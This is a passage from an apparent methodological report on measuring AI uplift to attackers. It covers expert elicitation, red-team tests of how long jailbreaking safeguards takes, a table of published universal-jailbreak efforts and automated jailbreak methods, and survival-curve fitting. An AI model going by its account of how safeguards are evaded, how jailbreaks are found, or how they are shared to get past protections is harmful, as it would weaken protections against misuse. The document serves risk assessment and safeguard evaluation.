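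They then divide the attack into steps, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts what attackers do into 14 types of action. To deal with the problem of dependent steps, they ask for the probability of each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. If s₁ to sₙ stand for success at each of the n steps, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is

P(attack) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

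where the vertical bar means "given that".

To make the link to capability tests, Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws that a model has to detect, exploit or repair. The researchers ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and picked five as markers. For each marker, they asked the experts to imagine an AI system that can solve that task and all the easier ones, and to estimate the probability that an attacker with full access to the system would complete a given step.

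The answers form a conversion table. To use invented numbers, an expert might say that attackers complete a step 20% of the time without AI, 25% of the time with a system that solves the second marker, and 45% of the time with one that solves the fifth. When a new model comes out, an evaluator runs the benchmark, finds the hardest marker the model can solve, and looks up the corresponding probability.

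Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers, and then answer again, to fill in the table for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert would have given 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten quantities and five markers, but the researchers cut some questions about steps that attackers nearly always complete.

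For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest values they found plausible, their confidence that the truth lay between those two, and their reasons. They discussed their differences in an online workshop led by superforecasters, then made their final estimates alone. A computer turned each expert's answers into probability distributions and drew thousands of random samples from them, taking all the values in a sample from the same expert. The resulting range of possible outcomes preserves the disagreement between experts.

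That took a lot of expert time for one scenario out of nine. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by giving the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional biographies and having it answer the same kinds of question in each role. A human specialist then checked the output for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, which has estimates from both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage done were as much as 70% lower than the human ones. A time-cost curve uses the probabilities, so the close match there is mildly encouraging, but it shows only that the model can reproduce human opinion on one scenario.

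Some of the answers made no sense. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline they were shown, and another gave the same number for all five markers. The simulated experts sometimes assigned less uplift to an AI system that could solve more tasks.

In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was lower with the AI of the time than with no AI. One reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the simulated experts' tendency to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a few very large values. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

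The method has two further limits for estimating a time-cost curve. Its conversion table stops at the hardest marker, so once models can solve that marker, every later model receives the same probability however much better it is. The method also estimates the probability that an attempt succeeds but not how long the attempt lasts, so it gives only one point on the curve, at an unknown time.

The conversion also depends on who does the work. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one virology test, experts scored an average of 22% and novices with models 28%, while the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. An analyst who used the model's own score to estimate a novice's ability would have overestimated it about twofold. The model's own score is a better guide in cyberattacks, where an agent can carry out many of the steps itself.

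### Are the benchmarks worth the trouble?

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of success, so the conversion is also expert judgement. A sceptic could reasonably ask why the experts don't estimate directly how much AI helps, without the benchmarks and steps. That estimate might be just as informative, and asking 50 detailed questions could make a guess look like a measurement.

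Murray and colleagues give two main reasons for using this longer method. When people publish specific numbers for each part of the calculation, others can see exactly where they disagree and work on that part. The benchmarks also let experts commit in advance to what they would conclude about a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas an uplift trial can only measure existing systems.

The Active Site trial provides a small comparison of the two approaches. The forecasters estimated the result for the whole core workflow at 12% and 27%. To decide how many people to recruit, the organisers had used separate figures for the three core tasks, which gave 18.8% and 40.4%. The true values were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the step-by-step calculation was further off.

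However, the step-by-step estimate shows where the mistake was. For growing cells, the organisers had assumed success rates of 53% without models and 58% with them, which was close for the internet group and somewhat low for the other. For the second core task, they had assumed 58.5% without models and 85.5% with them, but the results were 18.4% and 15.6%. Nobody could have located that error from the forecasters' two numbers. This is a single case, and the organisers' figures came from pilot simulations rather than a panel of experts. Still, it suggests that breaking a route into steps is better for finding errors than for avoiding them, and that an analyst who has the resources should collect both kinds of estimate and compare them.

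### A procedure for eliciting a curve

The procedure below adapts the four-part question that Murray and colleagues used. The analyst asks it for several lengths of effort, and the answers form a time-cost curve.

1. Give every expert the same written definition of the attempt, the attacker and the unit of effort.
2. Ask about a crowd, since most people find counts easier than small probabilities: "Out of 1,000 such attackers who keep working for 10 weeks, how many will have succeeded by the end?" Repeat the question for 26, 52 and 104 weeks, and then for attackers who never give up, which gives the plateau. Each time, collect a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence and the reasons.
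3. Do this for attackers without an AI assistant and then for attackers whose assistant answers everything. Name the assistant, or describe it by the test tasks it can solve.
4. Check the answers for consistency, as described below, and send any problems back to the expert without suggesting a correction.
5. Let the experts read one another's reasons and discuss them, and then have each one revise their numbers in private.

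Some simple checks are that the count must never fall over time and must never exceed the plateau. The curve with the assistant should normally lie on or above the one without it. If it doesn't, the expert may have made a mistake or may believe that bad advice will slow attackers down, which the Active Site transcripts show can happen.

Another check is to calculate the hazard that the answers imply. Suppose an expert gives these best guesses for attackers with the assistant and puts the plateau at 160.

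| Weeks of work | Successes so far, out of 1,000 | Average weekly hazard since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.40% |
| 26 | 60 | 0.13% |
| 52 | 150 | 0.37% |
| 104 | 160 | 0.02% |

The counts rise steadily, but they imply that an attacker's chances of success drop by two-thirds after the tenth week, nearly triple after the twenty-sixth, and fall almost to zero after a year. There could be a good reason, such as a slow step that many attackers finish at around nine months, but the expert more likely chose each number without thinking about the others. Asking the expert "What happens in the second half of the year that makes success more likely?" will usually show which explanation is right.

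The analyst can also ask the expert how many weeks it would take for half of the eventual successes to happen. In this example, half of the plateau is 80, and a straight line between the counts at 26 and 52 weeks reaches 80 after about 32 weeks. If the expert says 15 weeks, they have to change at least one of their answers. Similarly, the analyst can link the two curves by asking how long someone without the assistant would need to work to have the same chance of success as someone who has used it for ten weeks.

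Once the experts have given their final answers, the analyst should keep each expert's curve separate and wait until the fitting stage to choose a formula. The answers from before the discussion are also worth keeping, because they help show how much of the agreement came after it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range once they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The forecasts may have converged because the evidence was good, or because people tend to drift towards the group.

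## Measuring the time that safeguards add

Once an analyst has the baseline and unsafeguarded curves, they only need to know how much time an attacker loses to the safeguards to draw the safeguarded curve. Clymer and colleagues measure this time by having a red team try to get harmful requests answered while the developer records the hours. The test involves many choices, and cautious ones make the safeguards look weaker than a real attacker would find them, while flattering ones make them look stronger.

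### Which requests to test

Experts on the threat write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. Clymer and colleagues want the set to cover every stage of the route, in the same proportions as a real attacker's requests. Some of the real requests may be too dangerous to show to testers. A developer can replace them with safer ones, but then has to show that it trained the safeguards to refuse the replacements just as thoroughly.

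The measured time depends heavily on this set. Davies said in his talk that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other kinds of harm. Difficulty also varies within a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which outsiders sent Anthropic 113 reports of attempted jailbreaks, all aimed at the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Four reports contained a successful answer to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

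A developer could therefore make its safeguards look strong by leaving out the easy questions. It could also make them look strong by accident, if the engineers who build the safeguards see the test set and fix the safeguards for exactly those requests. Clymer and colleagues keep the test set from those engineers.

### A red team that tries hard enough

The red team in the example safety case consists of contractors, whom the developer hires for their skill at evading safeguards, and members of the public who join through a bug bounty. If these testers are better at evading safeguards than novices, they should take less time, so their times would be a cautious estimate of how long a novice would need.

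Skilled testers also need an incentive to use their skill. Clymer and colleagues pay contractors a wage plus a bonus that grows with the amount of risk their results imply, and pay bounty participants only for requests they get answered. They advise against giving testers shares in the company, because finding a serious hole might delay a release that would make the shares more valuable. Testers can use anything a novice could, including other AI models, published jailbreaks and a cash budget. They know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would.

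Anthropic's trial met several of these conditions. Anthropic offered participants up to $15,000 per report and told them how the system was built. But an answer earned its payment once it was half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer, so participants had no financial reason to look for a more powerful jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues list this among the trial's limitations.

The safeguards in the test also have to be no stronger than the ones the developer will release. The system in Anthropic's trial refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the company's chatbot site, which would be intolerable in a product, so the trial's results overstate how well a usable system would perform.

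A skilled, well-paid tester can take longer than a novice, because the novice may copy a jailbreak that someone else has posted. There is usually nothing to copy before a model's release, which is one reason Clymer and colleagues keep the red team working after it.

### What counts as an answer

Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). A low pass mark lets testers succeed sooner, so it gives a cautious estimate of the time that safeguards add.

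Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to run the grading. In the most realistic version, testers don't know the correct answer, and each wrong answer they submit carries a heavy penalty, much as a novice would lose time by acting on bad advice. Clymer and colleagues adopt a version with no penalty, in which testers can submit an answer every five minutes and see their score. The most cautious version gives testers the correct answer in advance, so they can tell at once when the model is wrong, which a novice usually can't do.

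A jailbreak can also make the assistant less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but got 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. It is therefore cautious, perhaps very cautious, to assume that a jailbroken assistant is as capable as an unprotected one. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the large difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce capability less.

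If nobody sets the criteria for a successful attempt in advance, people argue about them afterward. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

### One curve for each tester

The test produces an evasion cost curve for each tester, showing how many hours they had spent when they got their first answer, their tenth and so on. Suppose a novice on the unnamed route makes ten useful requests a week, and two invented testers, Ann and Ben, produce these results.

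| Requests fulfilled | Ann's hours | Ben's hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 200 |
| 10 | 60 | 200 |
| 20 | 120 | 200 |
| 100 | 600 | 200 |

Ann has to find a new way past the safeguards for every request, which takes her six hours each time. Ben spends 200 hours finding a universal jailbreak, after which the safeguards add no time to his requests.

If the test set contains only 20 requests, Ann looks like the more dangerous attacker. But a novice who works with the assistant for ten weeks needs 100 answers, and by then Ben is three times as fast. A developer who tested 20 requests and extended Ann's line to 100 would also assume that she never finds what Ben found. This assumption favors the safeguards, since she would have 480 more hours to find it.

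Clymer and colleagues let testers tackle the requests in any order. Testers naturally start with the easy ones, so the curve begins low. This is cautious, because a real attacker needs answers in the order the work requires. A developer who wants more realism can divide the route into stages and give testers the requests in that order, though this takes more work from the threat experts.

### Bans and patches

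Account bans are awkward to include in the main test because testers who keep getting banned spend their time getting new accounts instead of looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have been banned, and add a fixed amount to their time for each ban. At ten hours per ban, four bans add 40 hours. Testers still have a reason to avoid bans, because the extra time lowers their score.

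A separate red team supplies the ten hours by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the company's identity checks. Attackers can use illegal methods that these testers can't, so the raw figure overstates the time an attacker would need. Clymer and colleagues have experts adjust it to account for those methods. In the example, Ann's and Ben's hours are assumed to include any time added by bans.

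Patching causes the opposite problem. The developer in the safety case updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on the entire test set before the next update, whereas a novice might need only a few answers that day. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the system update after 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled a set number of requests, whichever comes first. They set the number at three, which their experts think is the most a novice could use in a day. If the experts are wrong and a novice could use ten, the test patches each jailbreak too early and makes the safeguards look more effective than they are.

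The developer also has to notice a jailbreak before it can patch it. In a test, the developer's staff may know which conversations succeeded, because the testers submit them for grading. To avoid overestimating the safeguards, staff should patch only the jailbreaks that their monitoring would have caught or that someone would have reported.

When successful jailbreaks are rare, a test gives the developer few chances to see how well patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak and giving them to different testers, so the developer can see how much each tester achieves before the patches take effect.

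### Combining the testers

Averaging the hours is the simplest way to combine the curves, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose one tester finds a universal jailbreak within an hour and another takes 20 weeks. The average time is about ten weeks, which suggests that an attacker who gives up at ten weeks gets nothing from the assistant. But if half of all attackers are like the quick tester, each of them has a 4.4% chance of success at ten weeks, so the average chance across all attackers is at least 2.2%.

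Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by treating evasion time as a random variable, with a spread of possible values. An analyst can calculate the probability of success for each tester's curve and then average the probabilities.

A more cautious method uses the fastest tester's time at every number of requests. For Ann and Ben, this gives six hours per request for up to 33 requests and 200 hours in total for any larger number. The method assumes that every novice is as quick as the best expert at each stage, which could greatly overstate the risk. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

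### From evasion time to the safeguarded curve

The next step is to turn evasion time into a lower probability of success. An attacker who makes Q useful requests a week to an unprotected assistant gets r answers in r/Q weeks. Their probability of success by then is p_pre(r/Q), where p_pre is the time-cost curve without safeguards.

With safeguards in place, the same r answers also cost E(r) weeks of evasion. The attacker reaches the same stage of the work after r/Q + E(r) weeks, and Clymer and colleagues assume that the probability of success at that stage is the same as before. This gives the safeguarded curve, p_post:

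p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Every point on the unsafeguarded curve keeps its height and moves to the right by the evasion time.

Ann spends 60 hours, or 1.5 weeks, on evasion for every ten requests, and ten requests are one week of useful work. So each useful week takes an attacker like her 2.5 weeks in total, and ten weeks contain only four useful ones. The whole curve stretches by a factor of 2.5, and its time constant, the 40 in the formula, rises to 100:

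p_post(t) = p_pre(t/2.5) = 0.2(1 − exp(−t/100))

The probability of success at ten weeks falls from 4.4% to 1.9%.

For an attacker like Ben, E(r) is five weeks however many answers they want. The curve doesn't stretch. It stays at zero for five weeks and then follows the same path as the unsafeguarded curve:

p_post(t) = p_pre(t − 5) for t > 5

At ten weeks, this attacker has had five weeks of full help, and the probability of success is 2.4%.

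| Weeks of work | Baseline | Unsafeguarded | 1.5 extra weeks per useful week | One delay of 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| 26 | 2.6% | 9.6% | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| 52 | 4.8% | 14.5% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| 104 | 8.4% | 18.5% | 12.9% | 18.3% |

The two kinds of delay have similar effects at ten weeks but very different effects after a year. A single five-week delay barely affects someone who persists for 52 weeks, while a delay that recurs with every request removes about two-thirds of the help they would have got from the assistant. Safeguards that force an attacker to start again with each request are therefore much more valuable against persistent attackers, even if each evasion is fairly quick.

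The equation assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they can't catch up later by asking more questions per day. It also adds all of the evasion time to the length of the attempt. If an attacker can do other work while a program searches for a jailbreak, the equation overstates the time that safeguards add.

Sharma and colleagues instead model safeguards as a chance of failing to get a detailed answer at each step of a long process. They set the chance of getting one at 60%, based on their most successful tester. If an attacker needs a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the probability of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This makes the safeguards look extremely effective because it gives the attacker only one try at each step. The shift equation is a better model here because it lets the attacker keep trying and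 counts the time this takes.

### When someone shares a jailbreak

Both safeguarded curves in the table apply only to attackers who do the work of evasion themselves. If Ben posts his universal jailbreak online, an attacker like Ann needs only the time it takes to find the post, rather than six hours per request.

If that takes her one working day, or 0.2 weeks, her recurring delay becomes a single delay like Ben's, but of one day instead of five weeks. Her probability of success at ten weeks rises from 1.9% to 4.35%, almost the same as the 4.42% she would have with no safeguards.

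This can happen even if Ben is a researcher or a hobbyist who enjoys the challenge, rather than an attacker. Clymer and colleagues point out that far more people can look for jailbreaks after release than before it, and that people who find them may share them without intending harm. The developer in their example pays people to report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. How long evasion stays easy then depends on how quickly the developer patches the jailbreak after release.

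The average time per request doesn't show whether the safeguards are vulnerable to this, but the individual testers' curves give a clue. If any tester's curve goes flat, that tester has found something reusable, and the analyst should also calculate what would happen if everyone had it.

### The missing floor

An attacker can always work without the assistant, so the safeguarded curve should never fall below the baseline, although the equation allows it to.

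In the table, for example, the curve with a single five-week delay is at zero after two weeks, while someone who never opened the assistant has a 0.2% chance of success. The curve stays below this baseline until about 6.3 weeks. With a recurring delay, the equation can put the entire curve below the baseline. Each week with the unprotected assistant is worth 4.75 weeks of unaided work, a saving of 3.75 weeks. If evasion adds more than 3.75 weeks for every week of use, the calculated uplift is negative, which would imply that releasing the assistant makes the world safer by wasting attackers' time.

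Some attackers might really waste time in this way. Someone who struggles with the safeguards for five weeks, gives up, and works unaided for another five has a 0.5% chance of success at ten weeks, half the baseline figure. But a developer shouldn't count on attackers making that mistake. The simplest correction is to use whichever curve is higher at each point:

p_safe(t) = max(p_post(t), p_none(t))

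where p_none is the baseline.

This is still not fully cautious, because attackers can use the assistant for some tasks and not for others. Suppose the safeguards don't cover half of the work, but on the other half each useful week requires nine extra weeks of evasion. The average is 4.5 extra weeks per useful week, which is more than the assistant saves. The equation gives a 0.9% chance of success at ten weeks, and the correction raises this to the baseline's 1.0%. That implies no uplift, even though an attacker could save time by using the assistant only for the half that the safeguards don't cover.

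A sensible attacker would use the assistant for the unprotected half and do the rest unaided. If the assistant speeds up both halves equally, work that would take one week with an unprotected assistant takes this attacker half a week with the assistant plus 2.375 weeks unaided, or 2.875 weeks. Their probability of success at ten weeks is 1.7%, well above the baseline. To account for this, an analyst needs separate evasion times for different kinds of request, and should assume that the attacker skips any request that takes more time than it saves.

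### What red teams have measured

Some published tests of safeguards report how long one team took to evade them, and others report the total hours that a crowd spent trying without success.

| Testers | System | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI experts | A leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, already public |
| AISI experts | A leading model released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | New universal jailbreak |
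| 183 active bounty participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with early classifiers | About 4,720 hours in total | No universal jailbreak |
| Bounty participants | Claude Sonnet 3.7 with later classifiers | 27 hours per jailbreak, on average | Four universal jailbreaks |
| Bounty participants | Claude Opus 4 with a newer design | 100 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| Bounty participants | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 1,736 hours in total | No universal jailbreak |
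| AISI experts | GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | About 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Bounty participants | Claude Fable 5 | About 1,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak |

The top two rows show the 40-fold rise reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The experts needed only ten minutes for the older model because they could use a public vulnerability, but they had to develop their own attack for the newer one. The comparison therefore partly reflects whether anyone had published a jailbreak, as well as how strong the safeguards were. The same experts might now need minutes for the newer model if someone has posted a jailbreak that still works. The ratio also comes from one test of each model. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack alone.

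The 4,720 hours in Anthropic's early-2025 paper are far more than seven, but they are the combined effort of 183 people, or about 26 hours each. An attacker in the running example who persists for ten weeks spends 400 hours. Many short efforts don't show what one long effort would achieve, which is also true of people's hours on a whole misuse attempt. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

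Anthropic's later tests produced some evasion times. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found four universal jailbreaks for a system of the earlier design, and that by the testers' own account each took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found one for a redesigned system, after 100 hours. These figures exclude participants who failed, so a typical participant would have needed longer.

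On the invented curve, a single delay of 27 hours lowers the probability of success at ten weeks from 4.4% to 4.2%, and a delay of 100 hours lowers it to 3.4%. The 100-hour delay therefore prevents less than a quarter of the successes. Safeguards of this strength would need patching, bans or another source of recurring delay to greatly reduce the chance of success for an attacker with ten weeks.

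Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest attempt took 30 hours and worked on more than five of the eight target questions. However, a bounty can miss jailbreaks that other people find. Participants also found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

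The figures for 2026 models are just as mixed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent sessions. The experts spent those six hours only once, and the evasion cost curve was nearly flat after that, at least for that set of requests.

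Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The *System Card* (2026) for the September update, Fable 5.1, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Neither statement gives a time, so an analyst can't put either into the shift equation.

Refusal rates also can't be converted directly into attacker time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on Astra for each success, compared with 2.4 on Sol. But attempts aren't independent, since an attacker who finds something that works will use it again. The refusal rate also doesn't show whether 12 attempts take an hour or a month.

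Human hours are also becoming a less reliable measure of delay as jailbreaking is automated. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's search for jailbreaks in four models also relied heavily on automation. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, random combinations of published techniques, with no human guidance, produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Red teams should therefore report the computing cost and elapsed time as well as the hours people worked.

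FAR.AI also points out that if one model refuses, an attacker can turn to another. If several assistants are good enough for the route, the attacker only needs to jailbreak the easiest one. A developer can accurately measure a delay of 100 hours on its own model and still delay attackers very little, because they may get the same help from a competitor's model with a jailbreak that costs $58 to find.

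## Fitting a curve to the data

A trial lasts a few weeks and an expert gives estimates for a handful of durations, but an attacker may persist for a year or more. To estimate the probability of success at durations between and beyond these, an analyst picks a formula with two or three adjustable constants and finds the values that best match the data. Most sensible formulas give similar curves within the range of the data. Beyond that range they can differ enormously, and how well they fit the data is little help in choosing between them.

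The analyst fits only the baseline and unsafeguarded curves this way. The analyst then derives the safeguarded curve from the unsafeguarded one using the shift equation, so any error in the unsafeguarded curve's shape carries over.

### The candidate formulas

Let F(t) be the share of attackers who have succeeded by time t, excluding for now those who would never succeed. Statisticians commonly use six families of formulas to model waiting times.

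| Family | F(t) | Hazard | A situation that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − exp(−λt) | Constant at λ | Each week is a fresh try with the same odds |
| Weibull | 1 − exp(−(t/s)^k) | Falls if k < 1, rises if k > 1 | Attackers try their best ideas first (k < 1) or learn as they go (k > 1) |
| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + (t/m)^(−β)) | Falls if β ≤ 1, otherwise rises and then falls | Attackers learn, then run out of ideas |
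| Log-normal | Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | Rises, then falls | Many separate factors each multiply the time needed |
| Pareto | 1 − (1 + t/s)^(−α) | Always falls | Each attacker has constant odds, but the odds differ greatly between attackers |
| Gamma | 1 − exp(−t/θ)[1 + t/θ + … + (t/θ)^(n−1)/(n−1)!] | Rises from zero towards 1/θ | The attacker must finish n steps in order, each taking θ on average |

In the log-normal formula, Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, so the logarithm of the time to success follows a bell curve. In the log-logistic formula, m is the median time to success. The Pareto distribution often has a minimum time above zero, but the version here starts at zero. The gamma row is for two or more steps, because with one step the gamma distribution is the same as the exponential.

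Any of these can have a plateau. If a share c of attackers would eventually succeed, the time-cost curve is

p(t) = c × F(t)

Medical statisticians call this a cure model, because they use it for diseases that never return in some patients. Both curves in the running example are exponentials with c = 0.2.

Leaving out the plateau can cause large errors at long times. Suppose an analyst knows only the heights of the two curves at ten weeks, 1.0% and 4.4%, and fits a plain exponential to each. At two weeks, the fitted unsafeguarded curve is at 0.9% and the true one is at 1.0%, a difference that no realistic trial could detect. At 104 weeks, the fitted curve is at 37.5% and the true one is at 18.5%. The estimated gap between having the assistant and not having it is then 27 percentage points instead of 10.

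### Including the people who never succeeded

The standard way to choose the constants is maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that would have made the observed data most probable. For a participant who succeeded at time tᵢ, the relevant quantity is f(tᵢ), the slope of F at that time. For a participant who had not succeeded when their trial ended at tᵢ, it is 1 − F(tᵢ), the probability of still having nothing by then. The likelihood multiplies these together over everyone:

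L = ∏ f(tᵢ) for those who succeeded × ∏ [1 − F(tᵢ)] for those who had not

If the curve plateaus at c, f(tᵢ) becomes c × f(tᵢ) and 1 − F(tᵢ) becomes 1 − c × F(tᵢ). If researchers know only that a success came between weeks 4 and 5, they use F(5) − F(4) in place of the slope, f(tᵢ).

For the plain exponential, the best value of λ is the number of successes divided by the total time everyone spent. Of the ten volunteers given eight weeks for a harmless task, three finished, in weeks 3, 5 and 7. These three spent 15 weeks in total and the other seven spent 56, so λ is 3/71, or 4.2% a week. That implies an average of about 24 weeks to finish, compared with an average of five for those who finished.

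If the plateau is allowed to vary too, the best-fitting value is 100%, because the successes showed no sign of slowing before the trial ended. But a plateau of 40%, with a hazard of 11% a week among those who can succeed, makes the data about two-thirds as probable as a plateau of 100% does, which is hardly any evidence against it. The curve with the 100% plateau predicts that 89% of people will have finished after a year, and the other predicts 40%. A trial of ten people over eight weeks is too small and too short to show which is closer, and the Active Site trial has the same problem on a larger scale.

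The likelihood also assumes that people who stop early would have been as likely to succeed as those who carry on. If volunteers leave because they are stuck, treating their attempts as merely unfinished makes the curve too high. Researchers should ask people why they left, and check how much the curve changes if they assume that those who were stuck would never have succeeded.

### A check that assumes no formula

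The Kaplan-Meier estimate is a curve that comes straight from the data. At each time tⱼ when somebody succeeds, the researcher counts the successes dⱼ and the people nⱼ who were still trying just before. The estimated share of people who have not succeeded by time t is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), over all success times tⱼ up to t

Suppose one of the seven unsuccessful volunteers had left after week 4. At week 3, one person out of ten succeeds, so the share who have not yet succeeded is 0.9. At week 5, only eight people are still trying, so one more success lowers that share to 0.9 × 7/8, and the success at week 7 lowers it to 0.9 × 7/8 × 6/7, or 0.675. The estimated share who have succeeded is therefore 32.5%. Counting the person who left as a failure would give 30%, and dropping them from the data would give 33.3%. The method uses the four weeks that person spent trying and assumes nothing about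 whether they would have succeeded later.

The estimate is a step function that ends when the last participant stops. An analyst can draw each fitted formula over it and discard any that strays too far from the steps. A plot on a transformed scale makes this easier to judge by eye. If the exponential is right, a plot of −ln S(t) against time is a rising straight line. If the Weibull is right, a plot of the logarithm of −ln S(t) against the logarithm of time is a straight line with slope k.

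The same method works on experts' answers, which aren't observations of attackers and so have no likelihood. Suppose an expert gives the unsafeguarded curve from the running example as 4.4%, 9.6%, 14.5% and 18.5% at 10, 26, 52 and 104 weeks, with a plateau of 20%. Dividing each answer by 0.2 to get F, then dividing −ln(1 − F) by the number of weeks, gives 0.025 every time. This is the constant hazard of 1/40 per week, so an exponential with a plateau describes this expert's beliefs.

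If the analyst had never asked about the plateau, the same calculation on the undivided answers would have given 0.0045, 0.0039, 0.0030 and 0.0020. The hazard would have appeared to fall, and a Weibull curve through the first and last answers would have had a k of about 0.65. That curve reaches 27% after four years of work and keeps climbing, whereas the expert believes only 20% of attackers will ever succeed.

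*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to automated attempts to make AI agents help with harmful tasks. It measured effort by the number of strategies tried, up to ten for each of 176 prompts, and counted a prompt as censored if all ten failed. Because every run ended in success or at the limit, the Kaplan-Meier curve gives the same result as counting the share of successes. The method would matter more if some runs had stopped early for other reasons.

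Talokar and colleagues also summarise each curve by adding up its heights over the ten strategies. An agent that complies with half the prompts at the first strategy scores 5, and one that does so only at the tenth scores 0.5, though both end at 50%. Such a score would be useful for comparing safeguards, but it describes only the range tested.

Researchers who want to compare two groups without choosing a family can let the hazard take a different value in every period. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for the step at which an AI agent makes a claim that ends the episode, with a limit of 20 steps. Applied to a trial with and without an assistant, the model would be

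ln[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = α(t) + βx

where h(t) is the hazard in week t, and x is 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for the rest. The α values absorb whatever shape the hazard has, and β measures how much the assistant raises the odds of success in a given week. In an eight-week trial, though, there is no α for week 9. To go further the analyst has to choose a formula after all.

### What attack data show about the shape

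Very few data sets record how long real people took to break into a system. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) drew on recorded experiments in which students attacked a computer system. The paper proposed that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed. In the standard phase, they use known methods, and breaches come much faster. In the third phase, they have run out of known methods and have to invent new ones, so their chances of success drop again.

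In the standard phase, the times between breaches looked exponential. This is the best experimental support for a constant hazard, but it covers only one of the three phases. Together, the phases imply a hazard that rises and later falls, as on a log-normal curve or a log-logistic curve with β above 1. Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, attribute breaches in the learning phase to pure luck, so an exponential fitted to the middle of an attack would overestimate the probability of success at the start.

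The times also measure the intervals between successive breaches by people who kept going. A misuse attempt, by contrast, has a single success at the end of a long process, and the attacker may spend most of that process learning.

The choice of students may also have mattered. For the pilot for these experiments, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) sought attackers with similar expertise because they did not know how to build expertise into a measure of effort. They recruited final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. A group of similar people is more likely to produce a clean exponential than the mixed population of people who might attempt serious harm.

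In the largest data set, however, log-normal and Pareto curves fitted the times to compromise better than the exponential did. The data come from Holm (2014), *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, which analysed intrusions detected across more than 260,000 computers. That sample is too large for the result to be due to chance.

But Holm measured the calendar time between malware detections. A computer that goes a year without a detection may have resisted hundreds of hours of attack, or nobody may have tried. Olovsson and colleagues had rejected elapsed time for this reason. Computers also differ in exposure, depending on who uses them and for what. If each computer had its own constant rate of intrusion, and these rates varied widely, the pooled times could still follow a Pareto curve. Holm's result is good evidence against using one exponential for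 a mixed population, but it is almost no evidence about how an individual attacker's chances change with effort.

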